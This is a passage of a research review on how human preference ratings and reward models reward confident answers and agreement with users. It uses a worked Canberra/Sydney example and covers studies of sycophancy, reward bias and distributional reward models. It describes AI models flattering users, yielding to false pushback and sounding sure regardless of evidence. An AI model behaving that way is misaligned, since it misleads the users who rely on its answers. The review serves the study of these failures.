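The preference for indirect language came entirely from the harmlessness half. When crowdworkers judged helpfulness, they preferred direct answers, which fits the dislike of hedging that Zhou and colleagues found. Preferred answers accepted more of the user's premises in the helpfulness half and fewer in the harmlessness half, so the results cancelled out when the researchers pooled them. Cheng and colleagues think the harmlessness result is explained by the many refusals in that half. An assistant that refuses a dangerous request also challenges the idea behind it.

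In the helpfulness half, the 19-point gap on accepted premises is far larger than any difference in validation, but it isn't necessarily a sign of sycophancy. Someone who asks how to get wine out of a carpet has a sound premise, and would be right to prefer an answer that just explains how to do it. *ELEPHANT* records whether an answer accepted the premise, but not whether it should have. Its measure of validation has the same limitation, because "I'm sorry to hear this" counts as validating whether or not the user behaved well.

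### When people rate an adviser who takes their side

Preference datasets show which answers raters chose, but the answers in a pair differ in many ways at once. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments that controlled whether the adviser took the participant's side. The 2,405 participants all lived in the United States.

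Two of the experiments used dilemmas adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose four cases in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined being the poster, without learning the forum's verdict, and read one reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. In one experiment, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. In the other, they told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system.

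In the third experiment, which was closer to ordinary use, eight hundred participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had made the chatbot either sycophantic or not, and the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

In all three experiments, participants who got the sycophantic replies rated their quality higher, trusted the model more, and were more inclined to use it again. The preprint of the same name by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) covers the experiment on tone and the live chat. In both, the average quality rating was 9% higher for sycophantic replies. The researchers estimated the effect at 0.64 points on the seven-point scale for the imagined dilemmas and 0.46 for the real conflicts.

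Participants who got sycophantic replies also rated themselves as more in the right, by about 62% and 43% in the two experiments with imagined dilemmas and 25% in the live chat. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively.

This makes the quality ratings harder to interpret. If a chatbot has just persuaded someone that they behaved well, they will naturally think a reply saying so is accurate, and may rate it highly as sound advice without realising that it flattered them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, the replies had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. Asking raters to mark down flattery may achieve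 little if they see the flattery as a fair assessment.

Each participant in the experiments saw only one kind of reply, whereas a preference rater who compares two answers can see that they disagree. A person who reads "you did nothing wrong" alongside "you owe your sister an apology" has a reason to think about which is right. We therefore can't infer from the 9% difference how often the sycophantic reply would win a direct comparison.

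### Why raters might side with the user

Courtesy probably explains some of the preference. A rater may mark down a blunt correction because it sounds rude, without objecting to the correction itself. The preference for emotional validation in personal advice fits this explanation, since much of what *ELEPHANT* counts as validation is ordinary sympathy. But courtesy can't easily explain Sharma and colleagues' regression, where matching the user's views helped an answer even after they had allowed for politeness and empathy. Cheng and colleagues also found that a warm tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, while the reply's assessment of their behaviour had a much larger effect.

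Other raters side with a mistaken user because they share the mistake. Sharma and colleagues' misconceptions test is the best evidence for this, because the workers had no personal reason to defend the user. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the judgements of more people, which should help when only a few raters hold a false belief, but much less with common misconceptions, which most of the raters may share.

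Some raters judge replies to their own messages, and they have the most to gain from hearing that they are right. This might explain why Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement with invalid moral claims so much more than Community Alignment's annotators did. But HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also judged replies to messages they had written, and their margin for invalid moral claims was only 3.4 points. Perhaps paid workers, who have to keep thinking of things to say, care less about the claims they type than Arena visitors do about theirs.

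Cheng and colleagues' experiments don't settle the matter either. Participants favoured the sycophantic replies by about as much when they imagined being in someone else's dilemma as when they discussed a conflict of their own. But the two experiments differed in other ways, and participants took the user's point of view in both. A better test would have users and strangers judge the same pairs of replies. It would also show whether it helps to have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers.

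A rater's preferences might also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained stress could shift what raters reward, but they have not yet tested this.

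## Do the same data reward both, and when do the two conflict?

Raters can reward confidence and agreement in the same set of votes. In Sharma and colleagues' regression on HH-RLHF, authoritativeness and agreement with the user's views were both among the features that best predicted which answer crowdworkers chose. Two other studies examine this more closely, one using votes from Chatbot Arena and the other using seven preference datasets.

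### Supporting the user and admitting limits

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, analysed about 5,200 Chatbot Arena votes on models from 2023 or earlier, excluding ties and multi-turn conversations. They analysed each kind of request, such as coding, advice or creative writing, separately because voters want different things from each, and used either 400 or 820 votes per kind.

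The researchers defined 29 properties an answer could have, including friendliness, an authoritative tone and admitting limits. GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers on most of them from 0 to 3. For each pair, the researchers noted which answer had more of each property, then fitted a logistic regression to the votes, much as Sharma and colleagues had done. They used a Bayesian regression, which started from the assumption that every property had almost no effect and moved away from it only as far as the votes justified. This makes chance findings less likely when there are few votes, but it may also make real effects look smaller.

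In 388 of the requests, the user expressed a subjective stance. GPT-4-Turbo judged whether each answer supported the stance unconditionally, "even if it is incorrect, unfair, or controversial". In these votes, voters liked support for the stance most, ahead of rich information and good formatting, and liked admissions of limits least. Li and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in a chart with an axis marked from 45% to 65%, so supporting the stance raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 65% at most, and admitting limits lowered it by roughly five points at most.

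So the same voters rewarded answers that supported the user's stance and marked down answers that admitted limits. But "supporting the stance" includes a lot of warranted agreement. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user planning a day in Paris asks for vegan food and no museums. GPT-4-Turbo counts both requests as stances, and voters would be right to mark down an answer that sent this user to a museum.

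"Admitting limits" also covers more than expressing doubt. It includes both "I cannot do something" and "you are right, I made a mistake". The first is often a refusal, and voters disliked admitted limits most clearly when the request was unsafe or conversational. The second is a form of deference, but it was probably rare in these data because a model answering the first message in a conversation has no earlier mistake to apologise for.

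Li and colleagues also measured confidence more directly, by having GPT-4-Turbo rate how authoritative answers were. An authoritative answer sounded confident and expert, even if it was not entirely correct. The average rating was 1.67 out of 3 for authoritativeness, 0.27 for persuasiveness and 0.17 for admitting limits, so most answers already sounded fairly confident. Four of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of authoritativeness on 85, persuasiveness on 93 and admitting limits on 95.

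The researchers ranked the properties in 16 overlapping groups of requests. An authoritative tone was among the three best-liked properties in two groups, exam questions and practical writing such as emails. Admitting limits was among the three least liked in the other 14. Persuasiveness never made the top three, and was among the three least liked in practical writing and in a miscellaneous group. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with hedges, where raters penalised doubt but did not reward phrases like "I'm certain".

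A small experiment also suggests that disliked properties matter more than liked ones. Li and colleagues instructed models to show either the three best-liked or the three least-liked properties for each kind of request. Two of the researchers then compared the models' answers to 80 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's ordinary answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rate fell from 23.75% to 3.75% with the least-liked properties, but rose only to 25% with the best-liked ones. Because the instructions changed three properties at once, the drop can't be attributed to admitting limits alone.

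### How much did voters care about errors?

Concern for accuracy could stop voters from rewarding a confident, agreeable falsehood. On average across the kinds of request, an answer with fewer severe errors than its rival, but otherwise equal to it, had a 62.86% chance of winning a human vote. When GPT-4-Turbo chose between the same answers, the chance was 76.19%. Moderate errors affected people's choices much less (52.45%, compared with 58.00% for GPT-4-Turbo), and minor errors hardly affected the choices of either.

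The comparison is somewhat unfair to the voters because GPT-4-Turbo had also identified the errors, so its choices were likely to match its own list. Of the 31 other language models that Li and colleagues tested as judges, the one most sensitive to severe errors reached 65.27%, slightly higher than the human voters.

The evidence on correcting users is more direct. GPT-4-Turbo found a mistake, bias or unfounded belief in 401 of the requests. Whether an answer corrected the user was the biggest influence on the model's judgements of these answers, but it had little effect on human votes. In conversational requests, which include small talk and value judgements, correcting the user was among the three properties that voters liked least. An assistant may therefore gain little by telling someone in a casual chat that Canberra is the capital.

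Li and colleagues acknowledge that their regression adds up the effects of the properties, so they can't tell whether a firm tone helps more when an answer agrees with the user than when it disagrees. They also can't say anything about pushback, because they left out longer conversations.

### The same feature in different datasets

Li and colleagues chose their 29 properties in advance and might have missed others. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used an algorithm to find how paired answers differ. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, only about four of which are active for a typical pair.

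The researchers gave a language model five pairs in which a feature was strong and had it describe the feature in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". They used a second model to test the description on 300 other pairs and dropped descriptions that didn't fit. They then used a logistic regression to estimate each feature's effect on the raters' choices, controlling for answer length.

Their win-rate effects compare an answer that has a feature with a rival that has less of it. An effect of −14 points therefore means that answers with the feature won about 43% of the time and their rivals about 57%. These are some of the effects related to confidence, including several from the longer lists in Movva and colleagues' 2025 version:

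| Dataset | Feature | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
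| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer or guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |

Raters in most of these datasets disliked evasive answers. In PRISM, though, they disliked both uncertainty and definitive opinions. PRISM encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a firm opinion from a chatbot is less welcome than a firm fact. Participants also disliked answers that declined to take any stance (−14). They apparently wanted the model to discuss the subject in a balanced way.

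The Reddit result comes from a dataset of comments written by people, where upvotes determine which comment counts as preferred. It suggests that readers like definitive advice from a person, but they may not feel the same about a chatbot.

The descriptions are only rough guides to the features. In PRISM, a feature described as a neutral, impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions has an effect of +5, while one described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone has an effect of −8. Since features with such similar descriptions can have opposite effects, a difference of a few points between datasets shouldn't be treated as strong evidence. The features also explain HH-RLHF poorly, achieving about 30% of a full reward model's improvement over chance there, compared with 93% in Chatbot Arena.

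Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might otherwise dominate raters' choices. They would probably have removed a question about Australia's capital too. The −14 in HH-RLHF therefore mostly reflects a dislike of vagueness in open-ended conversation, and is weak evidence of how raters treat a hedge on a factual question.

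### Is deference rewarded as much as confidence?

None of the features directly measures deference, because the algorithm processed the answers without the messages they replied to. The closest is one that Movva and colleagues call anti-sycophantic, which means taking a critical stance and stressing harms. Reddit users liked it, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked it. But a deferential answer can also have this feature, such as one that criticises fast fashion to please a user who hates it.

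The best comparison for agreement comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who studied three of the same datasets. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by about 18 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. That margin is close to the penalties for uncertainty in HH-RLHF (14 points) and for cautious framing in Chatbot Arena (21 points).

The comparison is only approximate, because Movva and colleagues controlled for length and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't. The agreement figure also includes warranted agreement, so it overstates the reward for sycophancy.

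*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which tested sycophancy and vagueness by altering answers to show one bias at a time, gives a lower estimate. People chose the sycophantic version only about 50% of the time, no more than chance, while AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. How much people like agreement may therefore depend heavily on what the agreement is about, and a developer who replaces human raters with AI judges could make sycophancy worse.

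### What happens when developers mix datasets

Developers often train on several preference datasets at once. If firmness has an effect of +8 on raters' preferences in one dataset and −8 in another, a reward model that ignored context would learn little or no preference from an even mixture. With four times as much of the first dataset, it would learn an effect of about +5. Its preference for firmness would then depend on how much of each dataset the developer happened to include.

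But a reward model also receives the prompt, so it may be able to learn both preferences. It could reward definitive answers to practical questions and balanced answers to questions about abortion. This works only if the prompts show which preference applies. Chatbot Arena's voters marked down refusals by 31 points, often because they preferred an unsafe answer, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers marked down answers that went along with violent or illegal requests by 14 points. When the same request could have come from either group, the reward model can't determine from the prompt which group's preference applies. Movva and colleagues warn that such conflicts may cancel out or affect the trained model in unexpected ways.

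A dataset can also fail to record a preference because its answers don't differ enough. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset could measure from those its raters expressed. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote all four answers to each prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that about 70% of the pairs tied on agreeability, so the raters had few chances to reward or punish deference. Adding such data to a mixture would do little to correct a bias towards agreement, even if the raters disliked flattery.

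### When confidence and deference conflict

Confidence is how firmly an answer states a claim, and deference is whether that claim follows the user's. "The capital is Sydney" is confident whatever the user said, but it defers to the user only if the user had said Sydney. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly describe sycophancy as a relation between the content of a prompt and the content of the response.

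Confidence and deference concern different things, so one answer can show both. Firm agreement with the user is confident and deferential whether the user is right or wrong. When the user is wrong, a rater has no reason to reject the answer unless they notice the error.

Confidence and deference conflict when being firm means contradicting the user. This can happen in the first reply if the user's question includes a false belief. For example, a user who wants to visit Australia's national parliament might ask for the best route from the airport to Parliament House in Sydney. The user needs to hear that the national parliament is in Canberra, about 300 kilometres away. Confident directions to the Sydney building would be more pleasant to read, but they would lead the user to the wrong parliament.

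The problem is harder when the user pushes back on an answer the model has already given. If the model has said "Canberra" and the user objects, it can defer only by abandoning that answer. Some raters may mark down "you're right, I made a mistake" as weak, and others may mark down a second "Canberra" as stubborn. Neither Li and colleagues nor Movva and colleagues measured this choice.

The two demands can also conflict when the user hasn't claimed anything. Someone who asks "Is my novel ready to send to publishers?" wants a clear verdict and probably hopes for a yes. If the novel is weak, a clear and honest verdict will disappoint them, so a kind answer has to be vague or false. The reply "It has real promise, and another draft could make it even stronger" avoids both a firm no and an outright lie. Raters who dislike vagueness may still choose it over "No, the plot doesn't work", and they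 might prefer a firm "Yes, send it" to either.

### Four replies to the Canberra objection

When the user insists on Sydney, the assistant can correct them or agree, and can do either firmly or with a hedge:

| | Corrects the user | Agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | "The capital is Canberra. Sydney is the largest city." | "You're right, the capital is Sydney." |
| Hedged | "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain." | "You may be right, it could be Sydney." |

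A rater who cared only about confidence and deference would rank firm agreement first and hedged correction last. Hedged agreement and firm correction each have one of these qualities, so their order depends on which quality the rater values more. Firm correction is the best reply, but a rater will reliably choose it over firm agreement only if they also value truth.

How much truth has to matter depends on which two replies the rater sees:

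| Pair | More confident | More deferential | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm correction, firm agreement | Neither | Agreement | Correction |
| Firm correction, hedged agreement | Correction | Agreement | Correction |
| Hedged correction, firm agreement | Agreement | Agreement | Correction |
| Hedged correction, hedged agreement | Neither | Agreement | Correction |

A rater's preference for confidence helps a true correction win when the correction is firm and the competing reply agrees with the user but hedges. It makes the correction more likely to lose when the correction is hedged and the agreement is firm, because the rater's concern for truth then has to outweigh the preferences for both confidence and deference.

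Raters who reward both confidence and deference penalise a model most for being honest about moderate uncertainty when a user disagrees. If the model is only 70% sure of an answer, a well-calibrated reply to pushback should admit some doubt. That reply is at a disadvantage against a flat "You're right", even though the model is probably correct.

Hedging can also be a way of deferring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list implicit agreement through hedging, and matching the user's level of certainty, as forms of sycophancy. "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain" leaves room for the user to be right, which "The capital is Canberra" doesn't. Raters choosing between these corrections may also be choosing between confidence and deference, although both replies name the same city. A rater who picks the hedged version might value its modesty or just find it more polite.

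*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) tested a similar set of replies. For each opinion, it used twelve AI answers that either supported or refuted the opinion, at three levels of confidence and two levels of detail. But it measured how the answers changed people's beliefs, not which answers they preferred. Asking people to choose between pairs of these answers would show whether confidence increases their preference for an answer more when it agrees with them.

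### One torn rater, or two kinds of rater?

Suppose 100 raters choose between firm correction and firm agreement, and 60 choose the correction. It might be that 60 of them would always choose it and the other 40 never would, or that all 100 feel torn and each has a 60% chance of choosing it on a given day. In both cases, the reward model learns a score difference of about 0.4 in favor of the correction.

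Comparing different raters can't distinguish these cases either, because two raters picked at random would agree 52% of the time in both (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Asking the same people again would distinguish them, because raters with fixed preferences would all repeat their choices, while torn raters would repeat theirs only 52% of the time.

Few studies ask the same raters to repeat their comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated some of their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, as would be expected if they chose their usual favourite 80% of the time. This is close to the 63% and 73% agreement between different people in Bai and colleagues' and Ouyang and colleagues' studies, so much of the apparent disagreement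 between raters may come from individual raters' indecision. But the sample is small, the tasks differed from those in the other two studies, and choices were less consistent when people had found one answer only slightly better.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, explain why a rater might be inconsistent. Some raters have no real preference and answer only because the task requires it. Others construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. The same rater may favour deference after noticing that one reply is rude, or truth after noticing that Sydney is wrong. These inconsistencies don't always cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority judgement about harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

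Raters can also be consistent and still disagree with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. The first might always choose firm correction, and the second a reply that lets the user save face. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference, because each rater will make the same choice again. Researchers need to compare each rater's choices across many pairs, or ask what the rater thinks "helpful" means. Clearer instructions may help if raters interpret the question differently, but people who agree on the question and want different things may need different replies from the model.

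A rater who shares the user's mistake, such as thinking that Sydney is Australia's capital, faces no conflict, because firm agreement seems confident, considerate and true to them. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if shared beliefs cause much of the bias towards agreement, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. The paper conjectures that this kind of rating produces more sycophantic models.

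We can answer only part of this question with existing data. Li and colleagues pooled all the voters, so their results can't show whether the voters who liked responses that supported their stances also disliked responses that admitted limits. Of Movva and colleagues' seven datasets, only Community Alignment has enough choices per rater to compare individuals. Its annotators disagreed most about formatting, with an estimated 18% preferring paragraphs to the bulleted lists that most liked.

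Annotators disagreed much less about whether an answer should give practical suggestions directly or reframe the question as an ethical or social critique. On average they clearly preferred the direct answer, and only about 4% would prefer the critique if individual preferences follow the bell curve that Movva and colleagues assume. This suggests that most annotators like directness, but it doesn't show how they would rate a direct answer that contradicts them. To find out, researchers would need the same raters to judge all four Canberra replies more than once, along with similar sets in which the user is right.

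## What does a reward model learn from ratings that reward both?

A reward model gives each reply one number, so that number has to combine any preferences for confidence, agreement and truth. Some invented weights show how this can work. Suppose a user has just insisted that Australia's capital is Sydney. A reply gains 0.6 for being firm, 0.5 for agreeing with the user and 0.4 for being true:

| Reply | Confidence | Agreement | Truth | Score |
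|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm agreement | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Firm correction | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Hedged agreement | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hedged correction | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Firm agreement scores highest, but only 0.1 above firm correction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose it over firm correction about 52% of the time and over hedged correction about 67% of the time.

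The confidence weight does not affect whether the highest-scoring reply defers to the user. It adds the same 0.6 to both firm replies, so their order depends only on whether the agreement weight (0.5) exceeds the truth weight (0.4). Raising the truth weight to 0.6 would put firm correction first.

The confidence weight does control how firmly the model states its answer. If raters disliked firmness, the highest-scoring reply would be "You may be right, it could be Sydney." Removing the preference for confidence from this reward would make the model less emphatic but no more likely to correct users.

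Developers can't read such weights directly from the ratings. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a superficial feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters. Suppose the firm reply in every training pair is also the true one. The raters' choices then determine only the sum of the weights on firmness and truth, which is 1.0. Weights of 0.6 for firmness and 0.4 for truth fit those choices perfectly, but so do 1.0 and 0, which would widen firm agreement's lead over firm correction from 0.1 to 0.5.

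### Sure at first, then yielding

When the user first asks what the capital is, they have stated no view for the model to agree with. A firm "Canberra" scores highest at 1.0, followed by a firm "Sydney" at 0.6, a hedged "Canberra" at 0.4 and a hedged "Sydney" at 0. Once the user insists on Sydney, agreement adds 0.5, so a firm "Sydney" scores 1.1, more than a firm "Canberra".

The weights are the same for the first answer and for the reply to a challenge. A model trained on this reward could therefore learn to state the right answer with complete confidence and then drop it when challenged, even though the raters' preferences are consistent.

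The same weights work well when the user is right. If the assistant had said "Sydney" and the user objected that it was Canberra, agreeing firmly would score 1.5 and insisting on Sydney 0.6. If most objections in the data are correct, the reward model will predict most choices well, and a developer who checks only its overall accuracy may not notice the problem.

Raters may dislike seeing a user flatly contradicted, which the scores so far don't reflect. Suppose raters subtract 0.7 for a firm correction. Its score then falls from 1.0 to 0.3, below the hedged correction at 0.4, making it the lowest of the four replies. The model would still begin with a firm "Canberra", because the penalty applies only after the user objects.

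This penalty also means that truth has to be worth more than 1.1, rather than 0.5, for a correction to score highest. The best correction is now hedged instead of firm, so it gives up the 0.6 for firmness. In this case the preference for confidence does make the model more likely to yield. If the model still corrected users, it would hedge, so it would sound sure when it agreed with them and unsure when it disagreed, whatever the evidence.

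It is unknown whether raters impose such a penalty. Sharma et al. and Li et al. couldn't have found it because they fitted regressions that only add up the effects of different features. A reward model reads the prompt and the reply together, so it could learn the penalty if the ratings contained it.

### When raters disagree with each other

Raters may also have different weights. Suppose 60% of raters choose firm correction over firm agreement with probability 0.7, and the other 40% choose it with probability 0.2. The pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, so the fitted difference between the two scores is zero, as it would be if raters chose at random. A reward model trained only on the larger group would score firm correction higher by 0.85, while one trained only on the smaller group would score firm agreement higher by 1.39. With the two groups pooled, a minor feature such as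 formatting could decide which reply scores higher.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the general case where something affects the ratings but isn't in the reward model's input. They call this hidden context. It could be who the rater is, whether they know Australia's capital, or how they understood the instructions.

Fitting a single Bradley-Terry score to such data provably ranks replies by their Borda count, a reply's average chance of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to appear.

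A Borda count can put a reply first even when most raters prefer a particular rival to it. Suppose two groups of raters always follow these rankings:

| Share of raters | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Firm correction | Firm agreement | Hedged correction | Hedged agreement |
| 40% | Firm agreement | Hedged agreement | Hedged correction | Firm correction |

Firm correction beats each of the other replies 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6. Firm agreement beats firm correction only 40% of the time, but everyone prefers it to both hedged replies, so its average is 0.8. Firm agreement therefore gets the highest score, although it is false and 60% of raters would choose firm correction over it. The fitted scores would predict that firm agreement beats firm correction about 68% of the time. Its advantage comes entirely from comparisons with the hedged replies,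 which it wins easily because raters share a dislike of hedging.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to misstate their preferences. If the larger group pretended to like firm agreement least, that answer's average would drop to 0.4 and firm correction would rank first.

Borda counts also barely reflect how much a choice matters to each rater. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. Averaging how much each student gains or loses would favour mentioning the grant. But comparisons record only which answer was preferred, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the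 average from them, even with unlimited data.

Disagreement doesn't do this kind of damage if hidden context acts like the same random noise on every reply, because the fitted scores then rank replies in the same order as the average would. That condition fails when raters largely agree about hedged replies but split over firm corrections.

### Learning a range of scores

To make such disagreement visible, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to give each reply a distribution of scores. One version outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. A reply that some raters love and others hate should get a wide distribution.

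Suppose one reply's mean score is 0.5 higher than another's. If both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the higher-scoring reply wins about 76% of the time. If both have a standard deviation of 2, it wins only 57%. The model can therefore attribute a narrow majority to divided raters instead of to two replies of nearly equal quality. An exact 50–50 split is less informative, because two replies with the same mean score would produce it whatever the spread. The model would have to learn about a division like the one over Canberra from how similar replies did in other comparisons.

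Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF without labeling which comparisons were about helpfulness and which were about harmlessness. In the version that uses means and standard deviations, the text itself explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone and 53% on both together. The lower share on the combined data shows that the method detected the mixture of two aims.

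They then used the distributions to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The two distributional models did so for 31% and 32% when the researchers compared mean scores. When the researchers instead compared scores near the bottom of each answer's range (the first percentile), the rates fell to 20% and 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons dropped by two points for one model and did not drop for the other.

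This cautious ranking may not help with sycophancy, because it favours replies that few raters strongly dislike. In the invented rankings above, it would favour firm agreement, which nobody ranks lower than second. We can see from a distribution that raters disagree, but not which of them is right about Canberra.

### Do reward models detect divided preferences?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for this kind of division in two datasets, MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five did. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference.

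The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. None of the causes is specifically about confidence or deference, but some of the disagreements resemble the choice between a firm and a hedged correction. In one example, a user asks why an ethnic group is privileged. One response talks vaguely about everyone's capacity for privilege and oppression, while the other says the user's assumption is wrong.

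If a reward model reflected such divisions, it should give similar scores to the two responses in a divided pair. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models separated the two scores about as widely when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the gap between scores is smaller for a randomly chosen divided pair than for a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Reward models that give each response a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, while guessing would give 0.5.

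Part of the problem might be that developers often keep only the majority's choice, which makes a 60–40 split look unanimous. But training on every annotator's label didn't improve detection by more than 0.01. The zero in the Canberra example therefore shouldn't be taken too literally. Getting a zero would require many raters to judge the same pair, and a real reward model also generalises from other pairs, where features such as length may have predicted the winner.

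Distributional models did better, at 0.55 to 0.65. Zhang and colleagues' implementation of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method reached 0.55 and 0.57 on the two datasets, but it picked the preferred answer only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with roughly 65–68% for most other models. Zhang and colleagues' own version, which also learned from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred an answer, matched the ordinary models' accuracy and detected disagreements somewhat better, at 0.62 and 0.58. That might be enough to flag pairs for a closer look, but the model would still miss many disagreements.

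### How reward models score stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether real reward models favor confident answers. They used about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is known to be better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer, drawing high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. They also added an instruction for the model to rate its confidence in its answer.

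When the researchers gave the same rejected answer a high score in one copy and a low score in the other, a reward model called ArmoRM scored the confident copy higher 2,598 times and the unconfident one 374 times. A well-calibrated reward model should do the opposite, since these are the worse answers and often wrong. The bias was much weaker without the instruction. These are ArmoRM's results, leaving out ties:

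| Comparison | Result counted | With instruction | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same better answer, high or low confidence | High confidence wins | 97% | 61% |
| Same worse answer, high or low confidence | High confidence wins | 87% | 53% |
| Better answer with low confidence, worse answer with high | Worse answer wins | 59% | 11% |

Without confidence scores, ArmoRM preferred the worse answer in only 8% of pairs. So random numbers and the instruction together were enough to make it prefer the worse answer in most pairs.

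The instruction may matter so much partly because the model has to rate how sure it is that the answer is "accurate or helpful". A rating of 2 out of 10 is then practically an admission that the answer is bad. Still, 13 of the 15 reward models that Leng and colleagues tested usually scored the confident copy of a rejected answer higher even without the instruction. With it, all 15 did.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, neither of which needs new human labels. One retrains the reward model on existing preference pairs, using a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each answer. The model learns to score the confident copy higher when raters chose the answer, and the unconfident copy higher when they rejected it. Before this retraining, one reward model scored the confident copy of a rejected answer higher 94% of the time. Afterwards it did so 38% of the time, and it was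 about as good as before at telling better answers from worse ones.

The other correction leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the stated confidence, scores the remaining answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. The reward is then

score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

where confidence runs from 0 to 1. If the average is 0.5, an answer that scores 1 gets 1.4 when the model states 90% confidence and 0.6 when it states 10%. For an answer that scores 0, 90% confidence gives −0.4 and 10% gives 0.4. The model therefore gains by being confident in its above-average answers and doubtful about the rest.

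The researchers trained two language models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with each correction. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They then measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Some of the results for Llama3-8B, in percentage points, were:

| Test | Ordinary PPO | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
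| School mathematics, with reasoning | 25.7 | 19.1 | 15.5 |
| Common-sense questions, answer only | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Common misconceptions, with reasoning | 47.3 | 42.8 | 32.9 |
| Professional knowledge, with reasoning | 43.1 | 43.3 | 38.0 |

Across both models, six tests and two ways of answering, the adjusted reward lowered calibration error in all 24 comparisons with ordinary PPO, and the retrained reward model lowered it in 23. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly in most cases. But the remaining errors are often large, and the models' stated confidence didn't always become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the misconceptions test with reasoning, the chance that Llama3-8B stated more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 59% to 52% with the adjusted reward. Some of the improvement in calibration therefore came from lowering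 confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

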